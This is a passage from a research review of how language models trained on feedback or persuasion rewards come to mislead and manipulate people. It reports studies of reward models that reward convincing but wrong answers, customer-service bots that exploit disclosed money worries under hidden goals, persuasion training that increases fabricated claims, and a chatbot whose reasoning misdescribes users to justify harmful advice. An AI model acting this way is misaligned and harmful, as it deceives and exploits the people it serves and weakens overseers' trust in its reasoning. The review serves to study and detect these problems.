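Chandna and colleagues found that the code cut the reading passages so short that 86–88% of questions could no longer be answered from what remained. The model often couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward models couldn't check it because they didn't see the passage, so training could reward little except sounding convincing. In the programming task, the code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

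They then retrained the reading model against the general reward model, this time giving both models the full passage. They also used a newer language model and had it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original study had found no improvement. When they cut the passage again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that access to the full passage accounted for most of the improvement. Even with the cut passage, accuracy did not fall as the reward rose, so the original pattern may also have depended on the older model or its instructions.

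According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team defended the missing information as realistic because human judges in earlier research had not seen the whole passage either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other help. Real evaluators do often lack information, but Wen's paper did not mention these restrictions, which make misleading answers much more likely to be rewarded.

The replication covered one of the three training set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluation. The original measurements still show that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models. But they are now weaker evidence that ordinary training produces such models, because training made the model more accurate in the corrected set-up. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in deployed systems trained on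 user feedback.

### Targeting without feedback training

More recent work shows that many models can already use a person's weakness against them when given a reason to. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as customer-service assistants. In one example, an airline customer who is very short of money asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. With no sales goal, the assistant always recommended the refund. When it had hidden instructions to promote the voucher, it gave the customer's tight budget as a reason to take the voucher.

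To separate targeting from ordinary sales talk, the researchers paired each message with a control that said the opposite, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now." They measured how often replies used the customer's situation as a reason to accept the option the company wanted, and calculated

$$\tau=(e_{\text{goal, vulnerable}}-e_{\text{no goal, vulnerable}})-(e_{\text{goal, control}}-e_{\text{no goal, control}}),$$

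where $e$ is the share of replies that did this. A positive $\tau$ means that the goal increased such replies more for vulnerable customers than for the others. Across nine open models, it was 6.7 percentage points for distressed customers and 10.4 points for those short of money. Customers who said they knew little about the subject were targeted slightly less than their controls.

Twelve of the 15 models targeted distress or money worries. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-6.1-sol showed no significant targeting, so following a company's instructions doesn't always lead to it. The goal came from a prompt rather than from training on feedback, and the experiment didn't measure whether customers would have taken the advice. Still, it makes one part of the simulated-user results more plausible. If a model already produces replies that exploit a disclosed weakness, an optimiser only has to make them more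 common.

Jiang and colleagues also trained small classifiers to recognise these replies. Among replies that pushed the company's option, the best classifier distinguished exploitative from ordinary persuasion with 79% accuracy from the reply alone, and 83% when the customer's message was included. General-purpose language models without special training reached at most 62%. A specialised classifier might therefore filter better than the judge Williams and colleagues used, though nobody has tested one during training on user feedback.

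Such a filter would be weakest against a vulnerability its developers had not anticipated. Jiang and colleagues trained classifiers on three of the four customer situations and tested them on the fourth. These classifiers ranked a random exploitative reply above a random ordinary one 73% of the time, compared with 84% for classifiers trained on the same number of examples from all four situations. Testing a chatbot with matched messages has a similar limit, because testers must choose which difference between users to vary, and few would think to vary a user's favourite colour.

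## Training language models to change minds

Training a model on approval can change people's judgement as a side effect, but developers can also train a model directly to change minds. They ask people how far they agree with a statement, have the model argue with them, ask again, and reward the model for the difference. Some researchers have done this with human volunteers, and others with simulated listeners, which cost less but may respond to things that would not persuade a person.

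### Learning from real changes of opinion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments of this kind with people. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom took part in the experiments, which covered 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation in which a model argued for it. They could stop after two exchanges and still collect their fee, but the conversations averaged seven exchanges and nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference, in points, between the two groups' average final ratings.

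The researchers used the early conversations as training data for two methods. In the first, they trained models to imitate the 9,000 most persuasive dialogues. In the second, they trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a person's opinion would move, given the dialogue so far. At each turn, the system used best-of-n sampling, generating at least 12 candidate replies and choosing the one the reward model scored highest. The table compares both methods with other ways of making a model more persuasive.

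| Change | Extra effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Choosing replies with the reward model, open models | +2.32 |
| Choosing replies with the reward model, commercial models | +0.63 |
| Imitating persuasive dialogues, open models | +0.26 (not significant) |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | +2.29 |
| Ten times more computation in basic training | +1.59 |
| Giving the system information about the person | +0.43 |

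The reward model raised the persuasive effect of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, making this small open model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained less, perhaps because their candidate replies are similar to one another, which gives the reward model less to choose from.

The figure for computation is the least certain, because it comes from comparing models that also differ in other ways. Among commercial models, Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness. Two similarly sized versions of GPT-4o, released less than eight months apart, differed by 3.50 points in persuasiveness, a difference the researchers attribute to OpenAI's later training.

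Imitation may have failed because a large change of opinion can come from a good argument or from a participant who was easy to persuade. Picking out the biggest successes would then select persuadable people as well as good arguments, and a model can copy only the arguments.

In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) measured how texts on ten political issues changed the attitudes of 835 Americans. They started with a small Llama model trained on conspiracy websites. Further training to imitate persuasive arguments increased the change in readers' attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations. The researchers then trained the model on pairs of arguments for the same claim, favouring the one that had moved earlier readers more. This added only 0.03 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

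The experiment is weaker evidence than the British one. Dalmiere and colleagues did not register it in advance, and they drew both stages of persuasion training from the same set of arguments, so the model had little new to learn in the second stage. Their GPT-4 texts also had no more effect than neutral texts, although GPT-4o clearly changed opinions in the British experiments. Imitation may have helped here because the model had been trained on conspiracy websites and so had much room to improve.

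### Dense claims and falling accuracy

The instruction to use facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.60 points in the British experiments, compared with 8.34 for an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques from persuasion research did worse than that simple instruction: moral reframing, which ties a position to the listener's moral values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's views before arguing.

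Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in each conversation to see why facts helped. Across the eight instructions they tested, each additional claim was associated with a 0.30-point increase in persuasion. They estimate that the number of claims explains 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between experimental conditions.

Random assignment shows that the instructions caused the differences in persuasion, but an instruction to use facts may change an argument's tone and structure as well as its number of claims. In open models, using the reward model increased persuasion by 2.32 points and added 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points each, those claims would account for only 0.35 points of the gain, which also suggests that something besides claims matters.

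The researchers had GPT-4o search the web and rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims. Its ratings matched those of professional fact-checkers well on a sample of 198 messages. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but the more persuasive methods tended to be less accurate. The reward model lowered the share of accurate claims in open models by 2.2 percentage points. Instructing the newer GPT-4o to use facts lowered its share from 78% to 62%. Imitating persuasive dialogues, which had not made models significantly more persuasive, raised accuracy by 4.9 points.

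Hackenburg and colleagues also used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations whose settings it predicted would be the most persuasive. These moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average, and by 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start. They contained an average of 22.1 claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in an average conversation.

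False claims might be especially persuasive, or they might be a by-product of producing so many claims. One test favours the second explanation, because the largest Llama model was no more persuasive when the researchers told it to use fabricated information than when they told it to use facts. However, the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test can't show how heavy fabrication would affect persuasion.

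These conversations mix accurate information with false claims, so they don't fit neatly into either of the categories El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish, rational persuasion and manipulation.

### Against expert human persuaders

If dense information drives persuasion, AI should have an advantage even over skilled people, because it can produce a lot of text quickly. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, with four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the three experiments on political attitudes, the AI systems, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were instructed to argue using information.

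Their human rivals included the best performers from an online persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, canvassers from a British fundraising firm, and 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table gives each group's effect compared with a chat about a neutral subject.

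| Human persuaders | Effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament's best performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI, read its instructions and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They then used 54% more checkable claims, but their improvement in persuasion was not statistically significant.

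Debaters averaged 54 words and about 95 seconds per reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers imposed the limit on randomly assigned conversations. But the limit changed length, speed and the number of claims together, so it does not isolate the effect of the number of claims.

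Across 13 groups of conversations, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants also seemed unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of their partner's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether they felt that the partner had lied or made things up. Rewarding a system for changing opinions in conversations like these would therefore do little to discourage inaccurate claims.

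The idea that dense information persuades correctly predicted that AI would outdo experts and that slowing the AI down would remove its advantage. That meets part of the test for a psychological explanation, but the idea doesn't yet explain why making many claims works. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include one that suits the listener, or people may treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. Hackenburg and colleagues say their data can't distinguish between these possibilities.

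In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, and a conversation with a canvasser raised it by 7 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years.

The effects mostly faded. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's effect on political attitudes fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers by text. Many people would not choose to spend 14 minutes, the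 median in the first study, arguing about policy with a chatbot.

### What simulated audiences reward

Researchers can train models for much less money when programs simulate the audience. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained eight-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models to win sales, votes and social media engagement. The models wrote pitches for Amazon products, statements for congressional candidates and posts about news articles, with instructions to stay faithful to the source. GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 readers choosing between two competing messages, and the researchers trained the models on the message most readers preferred.

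Another language model then checked for problems in messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or articles. The table shows results for models that were also trained to predict the readers' comments. "Added figures" are numbers that do not appear in the source. El and Zou count them as disinformation.

| Task and model | Wins against untrained model | Problem | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
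| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Votes, Qwen | 53.0% | Added figures | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Votes, Llama | 54.9% | Added figures | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Engagement, Qwen | 57.5% | Added figures | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Engagement, Llama | 52.4% | Added figures | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist language also became more common in the campaign statements, rising from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, though the product description did not mention the material. Another changed the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

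Deception usually rose with success, but the reported increases are easy to misread. The paper's summary reports 188.6% more disinformation on social media, based on Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. It also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from Llama models trained in two different ways, and the 14.0% rise amounts to about three more misleading pitches among 1,024. The test for disinformation is also crude, because it would count a true figure taken from elsewhere as disinformation and miss a false statement that contained no numbers.

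The results also depended on who the simulated readers were. In the main experiment, they were characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou repeated the work with readers defined by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models still won over the audience, and misrepresentation and populist language still rose. But added figures in campaign statements did not increase on average. Encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly, whereas it had risen in the main experiment.

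To check their results with real people, El and Zou showed 38 participants pairs of product descriptions and asked which would make them more likely to buy. Participants preferred the trained Llama model's version in 56.2% of 925 choices, close to its 55.9% success rate with simulated buyers. Training on a simulated audience can therefore make text more appealing to people. The check covered only the task and model in which misrepresentation had barely increased, so it does not show that people reward deception.

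El and Zou suggest that real audiences might penalise made-up claims because they can draw on outside knowledge. But in the 2026 comparison with human experts, participants mostly failed to notice inaccurate claims, which suggests that this safeguard is weak, at least in a short conversation.

Fabrication rose much more in Wei and colleagues' courtroom experiment, where a language model played the juror. Training a Qwen model with four billion parameters against a stubborn juror raised the average shift in the juror's belief from 0.49 to 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1. With stubborn jurors, invented claims increased from about one per case to more than six. The trained models used false information more often against stubborn jurors than against neutral ones.

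The 2025 experiments with people found no sign that inaccurate claims persuade better than accurate ones. Fabrication could still indirectly help a model persuade people, because a model that invents evidence can always make more claims.

### Does a model of the listener help?

None of these rewards requires the system to represent what the listener believes, though knowing this could in theory be very valuable. The economic theory of *Bayesian persuasion* describes how someone can influence a perfectly rational listener by choosing what information to reveal.

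Suppose a shop knows which of its phones are reliable, and 30% of them are. A customer will buy a phone only if it has at least a 50% chance of being reliable. Without advice the customer buys nothing, and if the shop reveals everything it sells 30% of its phones. But suppose it announces that it will recommend every reliable phone and three in seven of the others. The chance that a recommended phone is reliable is then

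$$\frac{0.3}{0.3+0.7\times\frac{3}{7}}=0.5,$$

which is just enough for the customer to buy. The shop recommends 60% of its phones and sells all of those, although the customer knows the rule and reasons correctly. To design the rule, the shop needed to know the customer's starting belief and the point at which they would buy.

In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) used this theory to train one language model to persuade another. The persuader's instructions stated the listener's starting belief and payoffs, but its reward depended only on the listener's final position. Reinforcement learning made even a model with three billion parameters significantly more persuasive, and the gains carried over to other simulated listeners. Cheng and You checked the simulation by asking 45 people whether the listener's changes of position looked reasonable, but they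 did not try to persuade those people.

El and Zou's experiments compare models trained only on readers' choices with models also trained to predict readers' comments. In head-to-head contests, the models trained to predict comments won 50.2% of the time for sales, 51.2% for votes and 51.6% for engagement. When GPT-4o-mini was the persuader, learning to predict the comments of the same kind of reader made it slightly less successful in both tasks tested. El and Zou warn that the comments may teach a model the style that simulated readers like, but little new about what they want.

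Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, found a much larger benefit from tracking beliefs. Their simulated listeners had hidden reasons for resisting a proposal, such as a dislike of pressure, and could accept it, accept it with a condition, reject it or remain undecided. After each reply, the researchers put three yes-or-no questions to the listener in a separate copy of the conversation: whether the persuader understood its worries, whether the persuader was persuasive, and whether it felt more open to the proposal. They averaged the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no" to get a belief score $B_t$, and rewarded the change:

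$$r_t=\frac{B_t-B_{t-1}}{2}$$

Each reward is half the change in the belief score, so a rise from −0.2 to 0.4 earns 0.3. Over a whole conversation, the rewards add up to half the difference between the final and initial scores, so the persuader can't earn more simply by talking for longer. The rewards also help when several attempts at the same conversation end in the same result. The final outcome can't be used to rank those attempts, but the belief scores may still show which came closer.

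| Reward during training | Listeners who fully accepted |
|---|---|
| Final outcome | 24.2% |
| Final outcome and a judge's score for strategy | 35.8% |
| Changes in belief | 19.2% |
| All three | 52.5% |

Rewarding belief changes improved results only in combination with the other rewards. Used alone, this reward produced a persuader that made listeners more receptive but often failed to win full agreement. Doubling its weight in the combined reward cut full acceptance to 30.0%, even though listeners ended with belief scores as high as before. The belief score is another proxy, and giving it too much weight pulled training away from the result the researchers wanted.

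Trained with all three rewards, the model learned to open about 80% of conversations with questions about the listener's concerns, then to offer detailed plans and ask for a commitment. Its instructions did not specify this order. With two simulated listeners that were not used in training, it achieved acceptance rates of 45% and 75%, higher than the other persuaders tested.

The gain from 35.8% to 52.5% is 20 more acceptances among 120 test conversations. Liu and colleagues report the best saved version from each training run, which may make the results look somewhat better than they would on new conversations. All the listeners were language models, whose answers the researchers could read directly as probabilities. With people, developers would have to ask about beliefs repeatedly or infer them from the conversation. The persuader never saw the belief scores, so the experiment supports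 using the listener's beliefs as a training signal but does not show that the persuader learned to represent them.

Evidence from people gives less support for listener models. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some systems a participant's initial opinion and their reasons for it. More elaborate versions also trained the persuader or the reward model on details such as age, education and party. None of these methods increased persuasion by more than one point. But they relied on a profile collected before the conversation, so the results don't show whether a system would gain more by estimating how a person's beliefs change from one reply to the next.

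## Whether trained systems hold a model of the user

A system trained to please or persuade people might develop a model of the user even though its reward doesn't require one. When people say such a system works "without understanding", they may mean that it has no model of the user, or that nobody has a psychological explanation of its effects.

### Competence without comprehension

The claim is easiest to defend for a headline test, because anyone can inspect its whole memory and find only a few counts of views and clicks, with nothing about readers' motives. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this kind of success "competence without comprehension". His examples included natural selection, which produces well-designed animals without foresight, and computers, which do arithmetic without knowing what arithmetic is.

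Success at a task doesn't show that a system has an explanation, even when a person would need one to succeed. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) discusses a standard psychological test in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and someone moves it to a box while she is away. A child who understands beliefs will predict that Sally will look in the basket. But a child could give the same answer by following the rule that people look for things where they last saw them. Early language models passed written versions of this test but performed inconsistently when researchers made small changes to the story.

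A language model is more likely than a headline test to understand people. Its training text includes novels, advice columns and psychology textbooks, and it can predict the next line of a quarrel better if it keeps track of what each person believes. Later training on approval or persuasion could draw on that knowledge, but it need not. A chatbot might be able to explain why flattery works and still flatter people only because flattering replies earned higher scores.

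### When adapting requires a causal model

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that adapts well to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. A *causal model* describes which things affect which others, and how strongly, so it can be used to predict the effects of changing one of them.

An invented example shows how an agent's choices can reveal such knowledge. Suppose a news site must choose between an alarming headline and a calm one. Worried visitors click only on the alarming headline and everyone else clicks only on the calm one, but the site can't tell who is worried. The alarming headline is better once more than half of visitors are worried. Researchers now make a randomly chosen share $q$ of visitors worried and tell the agent how large $q$ is. If a share $p$ was worried to begin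 with, the new share is $q+(1-q)p$. An agent that always picks the better headline switches from calm to alarming when this reaches one half. If it switches at $q=0.2$, then

$$0.2+0.8p=0.5,\qquad p=0.375.$$

The researchers have learned from the agent's choices that 37.5% of visitors were worried. They can repeat the procedure after changing something else, such as the day's news, to learn how that change affects worry. Richens and Everitt's proof uses the points at which an agent's choice switches to reconstruct the causes of the agent's reward and how those causes are related.

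Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and Everitt also allowed for *regret*, the amount by which an agent's average reward falls short of the best possible. If regret never exceeds $\delta$, the recovered probabilities $P'$ differ from the true ones $P$ by a limited amount:

$$\left|P'(v\mid\text{causes of }v)-P(v\mid\text{causes of }v)\right|\le\gamma(\delta)$$

The limit $\gamma(\delta)$ is zero for a perfect agent and grows in proportion to $\delta$ while regret is small. The result holds for almost all decision problems that meet these conditions:

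- The agent keeps regret low after any change to any variable in the environment, including those it can't observe, and after random mixtures of such changes. Each change must follow a rule that doesn't depend on the other variables.
- The agent adapts without retraining, using only what it already knows and a description of what has changed.
- The best action depends on how the environment behaves.
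- The agent's action does not alter the parts of the environment that determine its reward.

A headline test fails the first two conditions. If the audience changes overnight, its counts still reflect the previous day's visitors, and it can adapt only by collecting more clicks. The program that Dezfouli and colleagues trained to steer human choices also adapted poorly, since it had little success against a different kind of learner.

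Recommenders and chatbots that work with the same user over time fail the last condition, because they change the user whose later reactions determine their reward. Richens and Everitt expect that they could extend their proof to such cases. *General agents contain world models* (2025) gives a related result for sequences of decisions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that choose partly at random or see only part of their environment. The original result applies to an agent that can achieve every goal up to a given "depth", a measure of how much planning a goal needs. Quadrupling the depth halves the bound on the error in the recovered model. A recommender trained only to increase watch time may be unable to pursue such a range of goals.

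These theorems therefore neither establish nor rule out that today's engagement optimisers have causal models of their users. Even an agent that met all the conditions might not store the model in a recognisable form. Richens and Everitt show that its behaviour contains the same information as a causal model, which is what they mean when they say that robust control requires "understanding". Their result is compatible with Dennett's view, because a system can do well in one setting without understanding it, then fail when the setting changes.

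### What a chatbot writes about its users

Some chatbots can write out their reasoning before they reply, which might reveal how they represent the user. Williams and colleagues tried this with a chatbot trained on simulated users' ratings, although its training had not included written reasoning. The reasoning almost never led it to reject harmful advice. Sometimes the chatbot misdescribed the user's situation in a way that made the advice seem justified, and in rare cases it openly stated a harmful aim. Williams and colleagues call this "RL (reinforcement learning)-induced motivated reasoning".

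The chatbot could also name the character traits that went with its different treatment of users, although nobody had trained it to explain the difference. This is some evidence that the network held information about those traits that it could put into words. It is weak evidence about how the network produced its advice, because the explanations appealed to the user's well-being, while training had rewarded only high ratings.

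### Reading traits from a network's activations

Researchers can also look inside the network. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a simple program that learns to use these numbers to predict something, such as the user's age group. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) used probes to look for a user model in a Llama 2 chatbot with 13 billion parameters. It used conversations in which language models played users of different ages, genders, education levels and social classes.

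The probes were right 94% to 98% of the time, but that accuracy might not require a user model. If a simulated child writes about homework, for example, a program can identify the child from that word alone. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore trained classifiers on the words and letter sequences in the same conversations, without using a language model.

| Trait | Share of the largest group | Probe's accuracy | Accuracy from wording alone |
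|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 25% | 98% | 98% |
| Gender | 50% | 94% | 92% |
| Education | 33% | 96% | 97% |
| Socioeconomic status | 33% | 97% | 96% |

Garg treats the accuracy from wording alone as a "floor" and the best possible accuracy as a "ceiling", and asks how much of the gap between them the probe covers:

$$U=\frac{\text{probe}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}$$

For gender, with a ceiling of 100%, the rounded figures give $(0.94-0.92)/(1-0.92)=0.25$. Because the gap is so small, a difference of one or two percentage points changes $U$ greatly, so Garg relies on the direct comparison in the table. Some of the clues in the wording came from the model that wrote the conversations. When Garg trained the classifiers on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested them on Llama 2's, accuracy fell to between 76% and 90% for the three traits with suitable data.

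The published accuracies can't establish that the chatbot has a user model, because the traits can be inferred from the wording alone, but Garg stresses that these results don't show that it lacks one. Comparing probes with wording-only classifiers does support some other claims about what language models represent. In one published experiment, probes trained to recognise true statements about which of two numbers is larger also recognised correct Spanish translations 97% of the time, compared with 49% for a classifier that used only wording.

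Traits may be much harder to infer from ordinary conversations. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) tested whether Kimi K2.6, an advanced language model, could infer users' demographic groups from their conversation histories. The model did better than always guessing the largest group on only two traits, gender and English proficiency. A model might still represent a trait that it fails to name when asked.

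Even when a probe clearly outperforms a classifier based on the wording, it shows only that the information is present in the activations. To find out whether the network uses that information, researchers must change the activations and see whether the replies change. The dashboard's designers trained a second set of probes to steer the model this way. All of them predicted traits less accurately than Garg's word-based classifiers, but a probe's accuracy doesn't show whether steering with it changes the replies.

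### Persuasion that nobody asked for

A chatbot that argues without being told to can seem to have an aim and a view of the user. In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) tested when chatbots do this, using a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model and 600 claims. A simulated user expressed doubt about each claim, and the researchers checked whether the model's reply tried to persuade the user to believe it. They did not measure whether the replies changed anyone's mind.

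The researchers first steered the model by adding a vector for a trait, such as sycophancy or malice, to its activations. The steered models showed the expected traits, but their attempts to persuade did not consistently increase. Steering with a vector built from examples of persuasion didn't consistently increase them either.

Further training had a much clearer effect. The researchers used 1,014 arguments about harmless topics, after removing those designed to deceive. The model then tried to persuade far more often on some topics that were not in its training data:

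| Kind of claim | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless opinions | 59% | 72% |
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 59% |
| Weakening human control of AI | 25% | 33% |
| Controversial issues | 78% | 77% |
| Plainly harmful acts | 0% | 4% |

The model learned to imitate one-sided arguments and did the same on new subjects. It was not rewarded for changing anyone's mind and had no information about how listeners had reacted, so a user model isn't needed to explain the increase. The results come from a single small model, and the effect may be weaker when persuasive arguments are mixed with other training data.

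### Recovering what an optimiser found

None of this explains why the outputs affect people. To find out, researchers can study the winning outputs and look for what they have in common.

The most direct method is to change one feature at a time and assign the versions at random. Upworthy's click records couldn't show why headlines with question marks tended to lose. An editor could write a hundred pairs of headlines that differ only in whether they ask a question, and show each visitor one version at random. A consistent gap in clicks would establish that asking a question matters. Comparing first-time and regular visitors could then help explain why. If readers find questions evasive, both groups should avoid them, but only regular visitors could have grown tired of them. However, turning a question into a statement also changes the word order and often the tone, so even a careful edit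 may change more than one feature.

Predictive models can suggest features that nobody thought of, whereas an editor can test the effect of a question mark only after suspecting that it matters. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (2024), the economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan trained a model to predict from defendants' photographs whom judges would jail. They then generated pairs of artificial faces with different predicted chances of jail and asked people to describe the difference. One answer was that some faces looked better groomed, which the researchers could then check against real photographs and judges' decisions.

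For text, researchers can use a *sparse autoencoder*. A language model represents a piece of text as a list of numbers, and each number usually reflects several concepts at once. A sparse autoencoder rewrites this list in terms of a much larger set of features, only a few of which can be active at a time. In the example in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the list $x$ has 768 numbers for each token, which is a word or part of a word. The autoencoder has 6,144 features and allows eight to be active:

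$$z=\mathrm{Top}_8(Wx+b),\qquad \hat{x}=Vz+c$$

$\mathrm{Top}_8$ keeps the eight largest values and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts $W$, $V$, $b$ and $c$ to make the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible. Because so few features can be active for each token, each feature tends to represent a single recognisable concept.

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to generate hypotheses. As *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes, they convert each text into its active features, use a statistical model to select the features that best predict an outcome such as clicks, and have a language model describe how texts with each selected feature differ from texts without it. One feature that predicted more engagement with news was "mentions being surprised or shocked", according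 to *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). Robertson and colleagues had started from a theory about negative words, but this method needs no starting theory, as *Position* (2025), a paper recommending the approach, notes.

Movva, Milli and colleagues extended the approach to preference data in *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025). The outcome is which of two replies a person preferred, so the selected features can suggest what a reward model trained on the same data would score highly.

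A wide search produces false positives, as repeated headline tests do. If none of the 6,144 features had any real connection with clicks, about 307 would still pass a test at the 5% level. Researchers therefore need to test the selected features on new data, and *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) pairs the search for hypotheses with a separate stage of testing. Researchers also need to check the descriptions of the features. They commonly have a language model predict from the description alone where a feature will be active, then compare the prediction with the real activity.

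The method may also miss subtler influences. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) notes that most evidence for interpretable features comes from patterns that are easy to identify in text. Words of surprise are easy to identify, but the order of an argument may not be. And headlines that mention shock may do well because the stories are shocking, so researchers would still need to add and remove the expression of shock at random to find out whether it causes the clicks.

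### A worked case: does a persuader need to know its listener?

Language models often persuade people at least as well as other people do. Moore and colleagues tested one possible explanation, that the models work out what a listener knows and wants, then choose their arguments to fit.

To test this, the researchers designed a game in which a persuader tries to get a listener to choose a particular one of three policies. The persuader knows all nine facts about the policies, and the listener knows all but four. Hearing two specific facts will persuade the listener to choose the persuader's policy. But a listener who knows all nine will prefer a different one, so a persuader who reveals everything loses.

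The researchers varied whether persuaders could see what the listener knew and valued, or had to find out by asking. In the first experiment, the listener was a program that answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing and ignored rhetoric. In the second, people played the listener using values they were assigned, and in the third they used their own. The table shows how often OpenAI's model o3 and human persuaders succeeded.

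| Listener | o3, information shown | o3, information hidden | People, information shown | People, information hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 65% | 6% | 22% | 29% |
| People with assigned values | 66% | 51% | 35% | 34% |
| People with their own values | 94% | 43% | 54% | 37% |

When o3 played against the program, it could use a description of the listener if it had one, which is enough to count as having a user model. But it failed to build such a model by asking questions. When the information about the listener was hidden, o3 asked fewer questions than human persuaders did (4.7 per game compared with 6.1) and revealed about twice as many facts.

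In the second experiment, o3 persuaded human listeners about half the time even when their knowledge and values were hidden from it, although it asked an average of only 0.4 questions per game. Moore and colleagues calculated how the program would have responded to the same facts, and found that o3 would have won only 2% of those games. So o3 didn't need to find out what people knew and wanted to persuade them, which counts against the original explanation.

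In the second experiment, the listeners never made a worse choice than the program would have made from the same facts, and in 19% of games they made a better one, so they had not simply been fooled. They could volunteer information, and they could accept the persuader's choice when two policies seemed equally good, whereas the program kept its own. Moore and colleagues suggest that the sheer number of facts o3 supplied may also have helped, which would fit the findings on dense information. They did not vary that number at random, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

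o3 may have failed against the program because it planned poorly or had difficulty with an unhelpful partner, so the failure doesn't prove that it can't model people. o3 dates from April 2025, and newer models may do better. The third experiment is the least reliable. It has only 18 and 23 games for o3 after exclusions, and the large gain from seeing the listener's information depends on which games the analysis includes. Hackenburg and colleagues found that personal profiles helped very little, but their profiles didn't list the facts that would change a person's mind.

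### What each method can show about mechanism

These methods address two different mechanisms: how an output affects a person, and how the system came to choose it.

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Changing one feature at random | Whether the feature affects people | How the system found it |
| Sparse autoencoders applied to headlines or preferences | Which features go with success | Whether those features cause it |
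| Hiding information about the user | Whether success depends on having it | How the system represents it |
| Reading written reasoning | What the system can put into words about a user | Whether that reasoning produced the reply |
| Probing activations, compared with wording alone | Whether they hold information that wording alone does not reveal | Whether the system uses it |
| Changing activations | Whether the output depends on them | Whether the change affected only the intended trait |

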